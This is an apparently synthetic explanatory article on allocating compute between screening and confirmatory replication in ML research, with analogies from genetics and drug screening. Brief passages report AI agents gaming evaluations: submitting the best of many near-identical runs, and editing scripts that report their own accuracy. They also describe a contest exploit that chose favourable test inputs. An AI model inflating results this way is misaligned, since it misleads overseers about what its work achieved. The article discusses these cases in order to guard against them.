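# Dividing research compute between cheap screening runs and confirmatory replication

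## Why an apparent improvement has to be run again

Much of machine-learning research is trial and error. A researcher, or lately an AI agent, changes something in the recipe for training a model, trains a model with the change, and checks whether the score improved. Each trial takes compute (processor time), and a group with a fixed amount has to divide it between screening runs and confirmatory runs. Screening runs are first tests of many candidates (ideas, changes or configurations), with little compute spent on each. Confirmatory runs use more compute to retest the candidates that did well, with more repeats, fresh data or a larger scale. Geneticists, drug companies and firms that test changes to their websites face the same kind of choice.

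In programs like Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an AI agent repeatedly edits and runs a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. The edits are often tiny. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) lists several from such a loop, including a change of one optimizer setting from 0.95 to 0.97 and a swap of one normalisation layer for another. If the agent makes an edit like these, trains again, and gets a loss 0.010 lower, the edit is an apparent win, meaning that its screening result beats the baseline, whether or not the edit is truly better.

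The score here is validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token (word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Autoresearch expresses it in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}),$$

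where $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Raw text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model that scores 1 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes and not by tokens keeps the score comparable between models that cut text into different pieces.

### The noise floor

The script returns a different loss each time it runs. It sets the model's initial weights at random, and many scripts also shuffle the training data. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. Machine speed also affects the loss, because a machine that happens to run slowly completes fewer training steps in five minutes.

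Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier*, measured the effect on a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. Across 40 five-minute runs, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.016 bits per byte. In half of those runs, the only edit was renaming one variable, which doesn't change the computation. The renamed version still did better than the original script in 8 of 20 one-against-one comparisons.

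This spread between runs of an unchanged configuration is the noise floor. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one run, or about 0.023 here. An edit that did nothing would show a gain of 0.010 or more about one time in three, so the agent's win is weak evidence that the edit helped.

To estimate a noise floor, researchers can run the baseline several times with different seeds and take the standard deviation of the scores. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds this step into an agent for aerospace control problems. The agent runs a fixed baseline over a set of seeds, re-runs the top few candidates on seeds not used in the search, and credits a gain only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a similar rule in a public contest to train a small GPT model in as few steps as possible.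 Results must pass a statistical noise floor so that nobody can win by searching for a lucky seed.

A few repeat runs give only a rough estimate of the noise in a score. With three runs and normally distributed noise, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The estimate remains uncertain even with many more runs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) pools 27 scores from nine unchanged configurations on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and reports a standard deviation of 1.94 points, with an interval from 1.46 to 2.87. Scores for one of those configurations ranged from 27.8 to 34.4.

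A candidate can also be noisier than the baseline. When Zanolini and Le halved both the batch size and the depth setting of their model, the standard deviation over ten seeds was 0.112, compared with 0.011 for the unchanged recipe. A noise floor estimated from the baseline alone would have been about ten times too low for that candidate.

Training a large model repeatedly often takes too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) within a single training run. This takes little extra compute, but it probably misses the case where a whole run goes wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report such a case in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. After spending weeks building new training corpora to fix a disappointing score on Greek reasoning questions, they trained one configuration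 three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret.

### How many apparent wins are real

How far to trust a win depends on noise, the base rate (the share of all candidates that are truly better than the baseline), and power (the probability that a test detects a real improvement). The relevant measure is the false-discovery share, the share of declared wins that are not real.

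Suppose a group screens 1,000 candidates, 5% of which are real improvements. Its test passes 5% of the useless candidates (the false-positive rate) and 26% of the real improvements (the power). A one-sided test at the 5% level has this power when the real improvement equals the standard deviation of the measured difference. In the five-minute case, with one run on each side, that is a gain of 0.023 bits per byte.

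| | Declared a win | Not declared a win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly better | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Not better | 48 | 902 | 950 |

So the group has 61 apparent wins, and 48 of them are false. The false-discovery share is 79%, even though the test "only" errs 5% of the time on useless candidates. In general, with base rate $\pi$, false-positive rate $\alpha$ and power $w$,

$$\text{false-discovery share} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + w\pi}.$$

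A looser rule that keeps any edit with a lower measured loss has a false-positive rate of 50%. It would catch about 42 of the 50 real improvements but also accept 475 false ones, so 92% of its declared wins would be false. These counts of false wins are somewhat high, because some candidates are harmful and pass less often than a neutral edit would. Under the stricter rule, 21% of the declared wins in the example are real, which is within the 16 to 29% that evaluators have found among the improvements AI agents claim.

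The base rate, meaning the share of proposed changes that really help, is the number people know least about, and the evidence on it varies a good deal. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found in public logs of automated research that 70% of modifications helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onward. If each modification was judged by a single run, part of that 43% is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured a different task more cleanly. Language models rewrote their own instructions, and every rewrite was scored on 600 questions that were not used to choose it. After the first round of rewrites, only 4 to 39% of proposals, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they would have replaced.

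The test from the example gives a false-discovery share of about 20% when the base rate is 43%, and 82% when the base rate is 4%. Both studies also found that good changes get rarer once the easy ones are gone. A screen that was reliable enough in the first week of a project can therefore produce mostly false wins by the tenth, even if the test hasn't changed.

### The winner's curse

The best of several noisy results tends to overstate its candidate's true value, because the candidate came first partly by merit and partly by luck. This tendency is called the winner's curse. It affects real improvements as well as false ones, since a candidate can be truly better even if half its measured gain came from a good seed.

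The size of the effect is easiest to see with $K$ candidates that are all equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Every difference between them is then noise, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] = \sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal numbers: draw $K$ of them, keep the largest, and average over many repetitions. Hu and Tang give $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$ and $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$. With a noise floor of 0.016 bits per byte, the best of 4 useless edits will look about 0.017 better than it is, and the best of 16 about 0.029 better. Since $\kappa_K$ grows slowly, going from 4 candidates to 16 does not even double the overstatement. But it never stops growing, and a search that tries more things will report larger gains even if it finds nothing.

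If the candidates' true values differ, with standard deviation $s$, the expected overstatement shrinks to $\kappa_K\,\sigma^2/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, because the ranking then depends less on luck. The overstatement is therefore worst when a recipe is mature and only small improvements are left to find.

A fresh run removes the bias because nobody chose it for its result, so its error averages zero whatever happened in the screen. Reusing the old data leaves the bias in place. In Hu and Tang's experiments, loops that reused the same 16 questions to choose among rewrites ended with a score 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Agents can also exploit this bias without inventing data. In Owen's InnovationEval case study, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts it, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best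 one for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained without that selection.

The formula assumes that candidates' errors are independent, but they are often correlated. If a test set happens to contain easy questions, all the candidates' scores rise together, and this shared increase doesn't affect which candidate ranks first. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates contributes to the winner's curse. When every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overstatement is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what the formula gives.

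*Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measured how much reporting the best test score can inflate a result. Zhang and Zhao's own AutoML system, which chooses and tunes a model automatically, had been scoring all its candidates on the test data and reporting the best. On 58 classification datasets, they compared that best score with the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The best score was higher by an average of 0.11 accuracy points with 2 candidates and 0.27 with 80. A simple bound that treats the candidates' errors as independent, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, had suggested a gap of 1.30 points for about 40 candidates.

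The factor of five somewhat overstates the effect of the correction. The bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao's figure compares it with one that was already well chosen. Few of their searches reached 80 candidates, and $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is larger than the exact $\kappa_K$. Still, anyone who applies the independent-error formula to models that share a test set will overestimate the damage.

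Comparing candidates on a shared test set cancels the error from sampling questions, but it does not cancel seed noise, because each candidate has its own training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the training noise in their project at roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote.

### Chance, proxies and metrics

An apparent improvement can fail to hold up because it was due to chance, which repeating the run with new seeds can reveal. It can also fail for two other reasons that repeating the run doesn't address.

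Repeating a test does not help if the test is a proxy that does not transfer. A proxy is a cheap setting, such as a small model or a short run, whose results stand in for the expensive setting that matters. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) follows a set of small-scale training recipes through tests of 10 minutes, 60 minutes and 12 hours. The recipe that ranked first at 12 hours did not have the best average at 10 minutes. Training time may not explain the difference, because the stages used different seeds and the winner was also the largest of the final models. But if the ranking does change with training time, more ten-minute runs would only measure the wrong ranking more precisely, and the recipes would need a test closer to the real setting.

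An apparent improvement can also come from a metric that is flawed or that the agent has learned to exploit. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the script that an agent may edit also reports its own accuracy or running time, so the agent can improve the number without improving the training. Zanolini and Le describe a subtler case in ECDSA.Fail, an open contest in circuit optimisation. The test inputs depended on a hash of the submitted file, so contestants could change a meaningless number in the file until they got favourable inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 used this method. Because the scoring was deterministic, rerunning the same file would have returned the same inflated score.

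The causes can also occur together, and separating them takes work. Zhang and Zhao's system had appeared to win on 59.4% of the datasets they later re-ran, but under a corrected protocol it won on 34.3%. Picking the winner on the test data accounted for only 4.8 points of the drop. Most of the rest came from unequal compute, because the system had run for a median of 120 seconds against a 60-second limit while its competitors ran much closer to theirs.

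### How many runs are enough

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much results varied between seeds in a project that trained coding agents at the Allen Institute for AI. The project collected 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. Improvements in this field are typically 1 to 3 points, so a good many of them are no larger than the noise. In one experiment, one setting scored higher on two seeds, but another scored 2.2 points higher on the third. Testing every candidate with the same single seed would have hidden that disagreement.

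Their rule of thumb divides the difference between two methods by the typical run-to-run variation. If the ratio is below 1, noise dominates; between 1 and 2, the result is borderline and needs more seeds; above 2, the effect is probably real. They recommend using at least three seeds, or more when the expected gain is below 3 points, and treating any result with a ratio under 2 as preliminary. They also recommend checking that a gain carries over to other models, because they found that an earlier method scored 32.6% with one base model and 25.3% with its successor.

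Three seeds is a low bar. For a gain of 1 point, Shen and colleagues suggest about 15 seeds, although the formula they print beside that figure gives about 6. The formula covers the error of one average, and a comparison involves two, which raises the requirement to about 12 seeds on each side. Even then a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would miss the effect nearly half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a stricter formula, which asks for 90% power:

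$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds on each side, for a true difference $\Delta$. With $\sigma = 1.2$ and $\Delta = 1$ that comes to about 30. For their own, noisier project it came to 11 seeds for the largest effect they had seen and about 40 for one half that size, and they could afford neither.

By the same formula, the group with 1,000 candidates would need about 11 runs for each apparent win, so testing all 61 would take some 670 runs on top of the 1,000 candidate runs in the screen. The confirmation share, the fraction of all experiment compute that goes to confirmatory runs, would be about 40%. These runs would confirm most of the 13 real improvements among the apparent wins. But the screen has already discarded 37 other real improvements, and the group could have used those 670 runs to look for them or to test new ideas.

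The best way to divide a fixed budget between screening and confirmation can therefore be calculated, at least when the base rate of real improvements, the noise and the compute each run needs are known. In automated research, AI agents can propose and screen very large numbers of candidates in parallel, but confirming each apparent win draws on the same pool of compute, which may limit how much each additional agent adds.

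## How to calculate the split between screening and confirmation

Statisticians studied this kind of split in the 1950s for plant breeders testing new crop varieties and drug companies testing new compounds. *The Efficiency and Robustness of Screening Procedures* (Young, 1968) surveys their theory. In 1951, Cochran asked which testing scheme gives the highest average true yield among the varieties kept, when resources and the fraction of varieties to keep are both fixed. In 1958, O. L. Davies studied the drug industry's version. He treated each compound as either active or inactive and looked for the scheme that would maximize the number of active compounds among those accepted. Young notes that with only two kinds of compound, this is equivalent to maximizing Cochran's average.

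M. Schneiderman, in *Mouse to Man*, described a good screen for cancer drugs as one that raises the proportion of useful drugs among the compounds doctors can choose to try in people, but warned that a screen built only to raise that proportion risks throwing useful drugs away. The calculation below therefore counts the real improvements that a fixed budget finds, and uses a strict final test to keep false wins rare. *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control* (Feng, Basu and colleagues, 2017) sets up modern drug screening in the same way, maximising the expected number of true discoveries subject to a budget and a limit on the share of discoveries that are false.

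### The cost of a candidate

Suppose it costs $c_1$ to screen a candidate and $c_2$ to confirm one, counting all the repeat runs that confirmation takes. If the group promotes a fraction $p$ of its candidates, the average candidate costs $c_1 + p\,c_2$, and

$$\text{confirmation share} = \frac{p\,c_2}{c_1 + p\,c_2}.$$

With $p = 0.061$ and $c_2 = 11\,c_1$, this gives the 40% of the earlier example.

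The promoted fraction follows from the base rate $\pi$, the screen's false-positive rate $\alpha$ (the screening threshold) and its power $w$:

$$p = \pi w + (1-\pi)\,\alpha.$$

A budget $B$ pays for $B/(c_1+p\,c_2)$ candidates. A fraction $\pi$ of them are real, the screen passes a fraction $w$ of those, and confirmation, with power $v$, keeps a fraction $v$ of what remains. The number of real improvements found is therefore

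$$Y = \frac{B\,\pi\,w\,v}{c_1 + p\,c_2}.$$

A looser threshold raises $w$, but it also raises $p$, so the budget covers fewer candidates.

To get the two powers, take a candidate whose true gain is $\delta$, run it $r$ times with noise $\sigma$, and compare its average with a baseline whose value is already known. The power is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{r}}{\sigma} - z_\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $x$, and $z_\alpha$ is the cutoff that such a number exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.64 for 5%, 3.09 for 0.1%).

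### A budget of 10,000 runs

Suppose a group has a budget of 10,000 runs, the base rate is 5%, and every real improvement is exactly as large as the noise floor. In the five-minute training runs that Zanolini and Le measured, that would be a gain of 0.016 bits per byte. Each candidate gets one screening run, and each promoted candidate gets 16 fresh runs. The group accepts a promoted candidate if the average of its fresh runs passes a one-sided test at the 0.1% level. The average of 16 runs has a quarter of the noise of one run, so a real improvement is four standard errors better than the baseline, and the power is $\Phi(4-3.09)$, about 0.82. Treating the baseline as exactly known is a small simplification, since 200 baseline runs would take only 2% of the budget.

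With a 5% screening threshold, the budget covers 5,082 candidates, of which 254 are real improvements. The screen passes 66 of the real ones and 241 useless ones. Running confirmation on these 307 takes 4,918 runs, and 54 real improvements survive, along with an expected 0.25 or so useless candidates.

| Screening threshold | Power of the screen | Candidates tested | Candidates confirmed with 16 runs | Real improvements found | Confirmation share |
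|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8,157 | 115 | 31 | 18% |
| 5% | 26% | 5,082 | 307 | 54 | 49% |
| 10% | 39% | 3,532 | 404 | 56 | 65% |
| 20% | 56% | 2,227 | 486 | 51 | 78% |
| No screen | – | 625 | 625 | 26 | 100% |

Without a screen, the group gives 16 runs to every candidate it tests and finds 26 real improvements. Using 12 runs each, which is about the best a one-stage design can do here, raises that only to 27. Two stages roughly double the yield because even one noisy run removes most of the useless candidates before the group gives them 16 runs each.

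The benefit of screening depends on how the group measures success. According to Young, Curnow found in 1961 that a second stage raised the total gain from plant selection by only 15 to 20%. But Curnow measured the value of higher crop yields, so a slightly inferior variety still contributed to the gain, while the example counts only improvements that pass a strict test. Screening also helps less when good candidates are common. With a base rate of 40%, the two-stage design finds only about a third more improvements than the best one-stage design.

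Genome-wide association studies are at the other extreme, where real effects are very rare. These studies compare DNA markers in people with and without a disease. In the two-stage version, researchers test every marker on part of the sample and only the promising markers on the rest. Stanhope and Skol (2012), in *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs*, calculated that the two-stage design could cut the cost by up to 80% while reducing power only from 80% to 78%.

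### Why the optimum is flat

The best screening threshold in the example is about 9%, which gives 56 real improvements and a confirmation share of 62%. Any threshold between 5 and 15% comes within 5% of that yield, although the confirmation share ranges from 49 to 73%. This is because, near the best threshold, a stricter screen rejects real improvements almost as fast as the runs it saves can be used to find new ones. In *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs*, Li (2007) describes a first-stage threshold of 5% as usual in genetics, and accepts that most of the markers that pass will be false positives.

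Finney noticed the same flatness in 1958 and drew a simple rule from it, which Young calls the symmetrical scheme. It divides the resources equally between the stages and keeps the same fraction of candidates at each. A breeder who wants 20 varieties out of 2,000 would keep 10% at each stage. Curnow later found that this scheme stayed close to the maximum, including in some calculations for populations that were not normally distributed.

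Yield falls outside the flat region. At a threshold of 1%, the confirmation share falls to 18% and the group loses almost half of the possible yield, compared with only about a tenth at a threshold of 20%. A group that is unsure of its numbers should therefore lean towards promoting too many candidates.

The reason becomes clearer with a price for a missed discovery. Schneiderman reports a suggestion by the statistician C. W. Dunnett that losing a useful drug costs whatever it takes to find another one. In the example, at the best threshold, the group spends about 177 runs for each real improvement it finds. Confirming a candidate takes 16 runs and succeeds 82% of the time if the candidate is real, so it is worth doing when

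$$\text{chance that the candidate is real} \;>\; \frac{16}{0.82\times 177} \approx 11\%.$$

A candidate that barely passes the 9% threshold has about this chance. The 1% threshold rejects candidates with a chance of up to one in four, and the 20% threshold uses 16 runs on some whose chance is only 7%.

### How many runs at each stage

The example assumes one screening run per candidate. Changing that number affects the confirmation share much more than the yield. With two screening runs per candidate, the best design finds 57 real improvements and uses 47% of its compute on confirmation. With three, it finds 55 and uses slightly less than 40%. The finding that confirmation should take half or more of the compute therefore applies to single-run screens, and a group that repeats its screening runs can get similar results with a smaller share.

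Wason, Jaki and Stallard (2013) note in *Planning multi-arm screening studies within the context of a drug development program* that earlier work in medicine also generally found small screening trials to be the most efficient. Their own measure is the expected number of patients until a successful treatment is found, which is the medical counterpart of the 177 runs.

A small amount of confirmation, on the other hand, is worth little. In the example, using only four runs with the same strict test reduces the power to 14% and the yield to 21 real improvements, which is worse than having no screen and confirming everything properly. Sixteen runs is close to the best number, since the group finds at most 53 real improvements with 12 runs and at most 55 with 20. Young describes a similar result from 1956 by Grundy, Healy and Rees, who calculated how much further testing to give a single variety.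 They found that a small amount was never advisable because it could not change the decision.

Adding a third stage can help the group find more real improvements, about 71 instead of 56 if it promotes 20% of useless candidates to a middle stage of four runs and 15% of the remaining useless ones to a final stage of 16 runs. The gains shrink after that. Finney thought there was little to gain beyond three or four stages, and Davies, in a later paper, thought it rarely worthwhile to go beyond two. All of these figures are for a group that judges candidates at each stage only on their new runs. Pooling the runs from every stage would add some statistical power.

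### When improvements are larger or more common

If real improvements are twice as large, at two noise standard deviations, four confirmatory runs give the same power as 16 did before, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect. The best screening threshold hardly changes, but the group finds about 205 real improvements, and the confirmation share drops from 62% to about a third. If real improvements are instead half their original size, every test needs four times as many runs to be equally reliable, so the yield falls to a quarter of the original, about 14. If the group still screens with a single run, it finds only 12 and uses about 80% of its compute on confirmation.

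The best threshold depends little on the base rate. It is between 8 and 9% when the base rate is 1%, and between 12 and 13% when the base rate is 40%. A group that used 9% in the second case would lose less than 1% of its yield. When good candidates are rare, nearly everything that passes the screen is a false positive, so the compute needed for confirmation depends on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on the number of good candidates. A group that is unsure of the base rate can therefore still choose a good threshold, but it needs the base rate to predict how many real improvements it will find, which is 12 in the first case and 287 in the second.

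### When confirmation costs more

Confirmatory runs often use more compute than screening runs because the model is larger or the training time is longer. If each one uses four times as much, the best threshold in the example tightens from 9% to about 3%, and the number of real improvements found falls from 56 to 23. Confirmation's share of the compute still rises to about 70%, because promoting fewer candidates offsets only part of the extra compute per run. If the group also does four screening runs per candidate, it finds about 30 real improvements, and confirmation's share falls back to 47%.

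Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with a library of 51,840 compounds from a search for Alzheimer's drugs. They assumed a budget of \$500,000, a cost of \$1 per screening test, and confirmatory tests that were three times as precise, then varied the price of a confirmatory test.

| Price of a confirmatory test | Screening tests per compound | Compounds promoted | Confirmatory tests per promoted compound | Active compounds found |
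|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$2 | 7 | 4,936 | 13 | 524 |
| \$10 | 7 | 1,836 | 7 | 486 |
| \$50 | 6 | 1,136 | 3 | 444 |

As the price rose 25-fold, the best design promoted far fewer compounds and tested each one less often, but it still found 85% as many active compounds. Confirmation took 26 to 35% of the spending in these designs, well below its share in the 10,000-run example. This was partly because the active compounds had large effects and partly because the library was fixed, so spare money could be spent on repeat screening but not on new compounds.

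Another way to save compute is to avoid confirming the same discovery several times. Neighbouring DNA markers tend to be inherited together, so one real effect makes a cluster of markers pass the screen. Li promoted only the strongest marker in each cluster. In simulated data, this cut the number of markers going to the second stage from 1,846 to 781 on average, and located the disease gene about as precisely. A research group could do the same with near-identical edits, although it would need a way to recognise them.

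### When ideas are scarce or plentiful

The best design in the example screens about 3,760 candidates. A group with only 1,000 candidates, 50 of them real, can't spend its whole budget that way. If it screens each candidate once, it has 9,000 runs left, enough to confirm more than half of them. This plan spends 90% of the budget on confirmation and finds about 35 of the 50 real candidates. A better plan is to screen each candidate six times and give 25 confirmation runs to each of the best 160, which finds about 44 and lowers the confirmation share to 40%. A group with few candidates therefore does better with more runs per candidate at both stages, and whether its confirmation share goes up or down depends on whether it repeats the screen.

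Ideas can also take a lot of work to develop even when they are plentiful. If proposing and coding a candidate takes as many resources as running it once, $c_1$ doubles, and the best threshold loosens from 9% to about 15%. A group that has put more work into each candidate should therefore discard candidates less readily.

When ideas are plentiful, it can be right to leave some untested. *Understanding the Screening Process of New Molecules*, by Hook, Kulesza and colleagues, simulated how the agricultural company Syngenta narrows about 1,000 new compounds a year to 20 for field trials. When the budget was twice the minimum needed to take 20 compounds through every stage, the best plan was to test all 1,000 in the first stage. When it was only 5% above the minimum, the best plan was to leave some compounds, chosen at random, untested and save the money for later stages. The simulation's parameters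 were illustrative, not fitted to Syngenta's data, but Finney had already found that discarding some candidates at random could considerably raise the expected gain when tests were noisy or selection was severe. In the 10,000-run example, too, candidates beyond the first 3,760 or so add nothing to the yield unless they are better than the rest. This limits how many researchers, human or AI, the budget can usefully support.

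Budgets also change partway through a project. Stanhope and Skol took designs planned for 78% power, cut their funding by 10, 25 or 50%, and recalculated the best split for the remaining money. The new designs kept a substantial part of the planned power even after large cuts.

### When false wins are costly

The 0.1% level of the final test is a choice. Young argues that significance tests have little relevance to screening because the candidates almost certainly differ, so enough testing would make any difference significant, and every extra test on one candidate delays the search for others. How strict the final test should be depends on how much harm a false win would do. The table shows roughly the best design for four levels of the final test, with the other assumptions unchanged.

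| Level of the final test | Confirmatory runs per candidate | Screening threshold | Real improvements found | False wins | Confirmation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 15% | 96 | 36 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 12% | 73 | 5 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 9% | 56 | 0.3 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 22 | 7% | 47 | 0.02 | 64% |

Confirmation gets a larger share of the compute when false wins do more harm, but the share rises by only 14 percentage points from the loosest test to the strictest. The rise is small because the screen promotes fewer candidates, although each one gets more runs. The number of real improvements changes much more, falling by half.

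Relaxing the final test's threshold from 0.1% to 1% adds about 17 real improvements and between four and five false wins. This is worthwhile unless one false win does more harm than 3.7 real improvements do good. Relaxing it further to 5% adds another 23 real improvements and 31 false wins, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a false win is less than about three quarters of the benefit from a real improvement. Keeping a small change to a training recipe that has no effect may do almost no harm. It does much more harm if the group scales it up to an expensive training run or builds months of further work on it.

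In medicine, the harms of false positives and false negatives are hard to express in the same units. A false positive means patients get an ineffective drug, possibly in place of a better one, and a false negative deprives them of a drug that works. E. P. King, who worked on drug screening in the 1960s, called the problem of putting a number on the discovery of a cure "exceedingly nasty". A research group can at least measure both errors in compute, by counting the runs it would take to replace a lost improvement and the runs it would waste by building on a false one.

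## The case for replicating every winner on fresh data

In the 10,000-run example, the group judges each promoted candidate only on its 16 new runs. Many researchers would make this a fixed rule and count an apparent win as a discovery only after it has held up on data that wasn't used to select it.

The main reason to replicate every winner is that real and false winners get similar scores in a screen. At the 5% screening threshold, the useless candidates that pass beat the baseline by an average of 2.06 noise standard deviations, and the real improvements that pass beat it by an average of 2.25, although their true gain is only 1. A winning score of 2.2 is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of candidate produced it. In fresh runs, the useless candidates average zero and the real ones average 1, a difference that 16 runs can usually detect.

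A group that uses the inflated score to plan its confirmation will also do too few runs. If it took 2.25 for the true gain, it would do only about a fifth of the runs it needs. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends larger samples for replication in genetics.

Rerunning a winner with new seeds removes the selection bias but not the errors that all the runs share, such as a bug in the scoring script or an accidental pattern in the test set. Supporters of replicating every winner therefore often want new test data as well, and sometimes new code.

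### How geneticists came to require replication

Geneticists adopted the rule after many published findings failed to replicate. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene they suspect for biological reasons and check whether one of its variants is more common in people with a disease. *Genetics in psychiatry* describes a 2002 survey by Hirschhorn and colleagues of 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times. Only 6 replicated consistently, meaning in at least 75% of the follow-up studies. A later analysis pooled the follow-up studies of 25 associations and found support for 8. So perhaps a third of the original claims were real, but the effects were very modest.

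*Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 depression studies of over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. An expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that Border and colleagues later examined 18 of the most studied genes and found little evidence that any of them affected the risk of depression.

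*Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* describes a study that compared nine variants of one gene in 40 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 42 people without it. Four of the variants passed the 5% significance level, but none met the stricter level of about 0.006 (0.05/9) set by a standard correction for nine tests. In UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people, the same four variants had P-values between 0.71 and 0.97, which gave no sign of any association.

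Genome-wide association studies made the problem of multiple tests much larger, because they test every common marker and not just a few suspects. They also led to a standard threshold, a P-value of 5×10⁻⁸. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* goes through the arithmetic behind it. Tests of neighbouring markers overlap, and the International HapMap Consortium estimated that testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests. Rounding up to a million gives

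$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5\times 10^{-8}.$$

A result has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to pass, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole study at about 5%. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, reached a similar threshold by permutation. They shuffled the labels in real British genotype data so that any association was due to chance, then extrapolated to an unlimited number of markers and got a p-value threshold of 7.2×10⁻⁸.

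Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, credit the strict threshold with making results in the field reproducible. *Efficient Replication of over 180 Genetic Associations with Self-Reported Medical Data* supports this. It retested published associations on new data, and 93 replicated, compared with about 133 expected for the sample sizes. That is far better than the candidate-gene record, and better than feared in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, which warned that even powerful, well-designed studies would produce results that were very difficult to replicate.

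Replication is still necessary with a strict threshold, because a tiny P-value can come from an error that affects a whole study. If a laboratory makes more genotyping errors with patients' DNA than with healthy volunteers', a larger sample only makes the false association more significant. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, the NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007) therefore recommended checking notable results with a second genotyping technology. The group also set out criteria for a positive replication. The table lists the main ones, with a rough equivalent for a change to a training recipe.

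| Criterion in genetics | Rough equivalent for a training recipe |
|---|---|
| A sample large enough to tell the proposed effect from no effect | Enough runs to detect the true gain, which is probably smaller than the screening gain |
| Preferably an independent data set, and not one good study split into two weak ones | New seeds and new test data |
| The same or a very similar trait, in a similar population | The same metric, model and training set-up |
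| The same variant (or one almost always inherited with it), with an effect of similar size in the same direction | The same change, with a gain of similar size |
| Significance first under the genetic model of the initial study | The original analysis before any other |
| Where possible, a smaller P-value when both studies are combined | Stronger evidence from all the runs together than from the screen |

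The working group wanted failed replications published too, provided the study had enough power to detect the effect, so that other researchers would know which findings to stop pursuing. It also wanted conclusive replication before anyone went far with the expensive work of finding out what a variant does, except where replication would be unethical or no more patients existed.

Many geneticists replicated in stages to save money. In *Asthma-susceptibility variants identified using probands in case-control and family-based analyses*, Himes, Lasky-Su and colleagues (2010) screened about half a million variants in American children with asthma. They retested 1,378 of them in 583 Costa Rican families, and 78 passed a one-sided test at the 5% level. Chance alone would give about 69, so most of the 78 were probably false. After tests in two more populations, the best variant had a combined P-value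 of 3.5×10⁻⁵, which is only just significant after correction for 1,378 tests.

The variants ranked highest in the original screen did little better. Himes and colleagues retested 18 of those with the smallest P-values, and only one passed. But a variant can fail a retest even when its effect is real. Four of the 18 lie close to a variant in a region that earlier work had linked to asthma in several populations. Their P-values in the Costa Rican families were between 0.06 and 0.15, so the sample was probably too small for a real effect to pass the 5% threshold.

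### A study with two cohorts

Winsvold, Kitsos and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-Wide Association Study of 2,093 Cases With Idiopathic Polyneuropathy*, applied a strict gate and then pooled their data, so their results show what they would have concluded under each approach. They were looking for genetic causes of otherwise unexplained nerve damage. Their discovery cohort was the Trøndelag Health Study, a Norwegian survey with 1,147 patients and 62,204 healthy participants, and their replication cohort was UK Biobank, with 946 patients.

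Three rare variants passed the 5×10⁻⁸ threshold in the Norwegian data, and each appeared to multiply the odds of the disease by more than ten. Two could not be checked in the British data, which contained neither the variants nor any close neighbours that could stand in for them. The third had a P-value of 0.65 there. Without a second cohort, Winsvold and colleagues might have reported three very large genetic effects, at least one of which was probably false.

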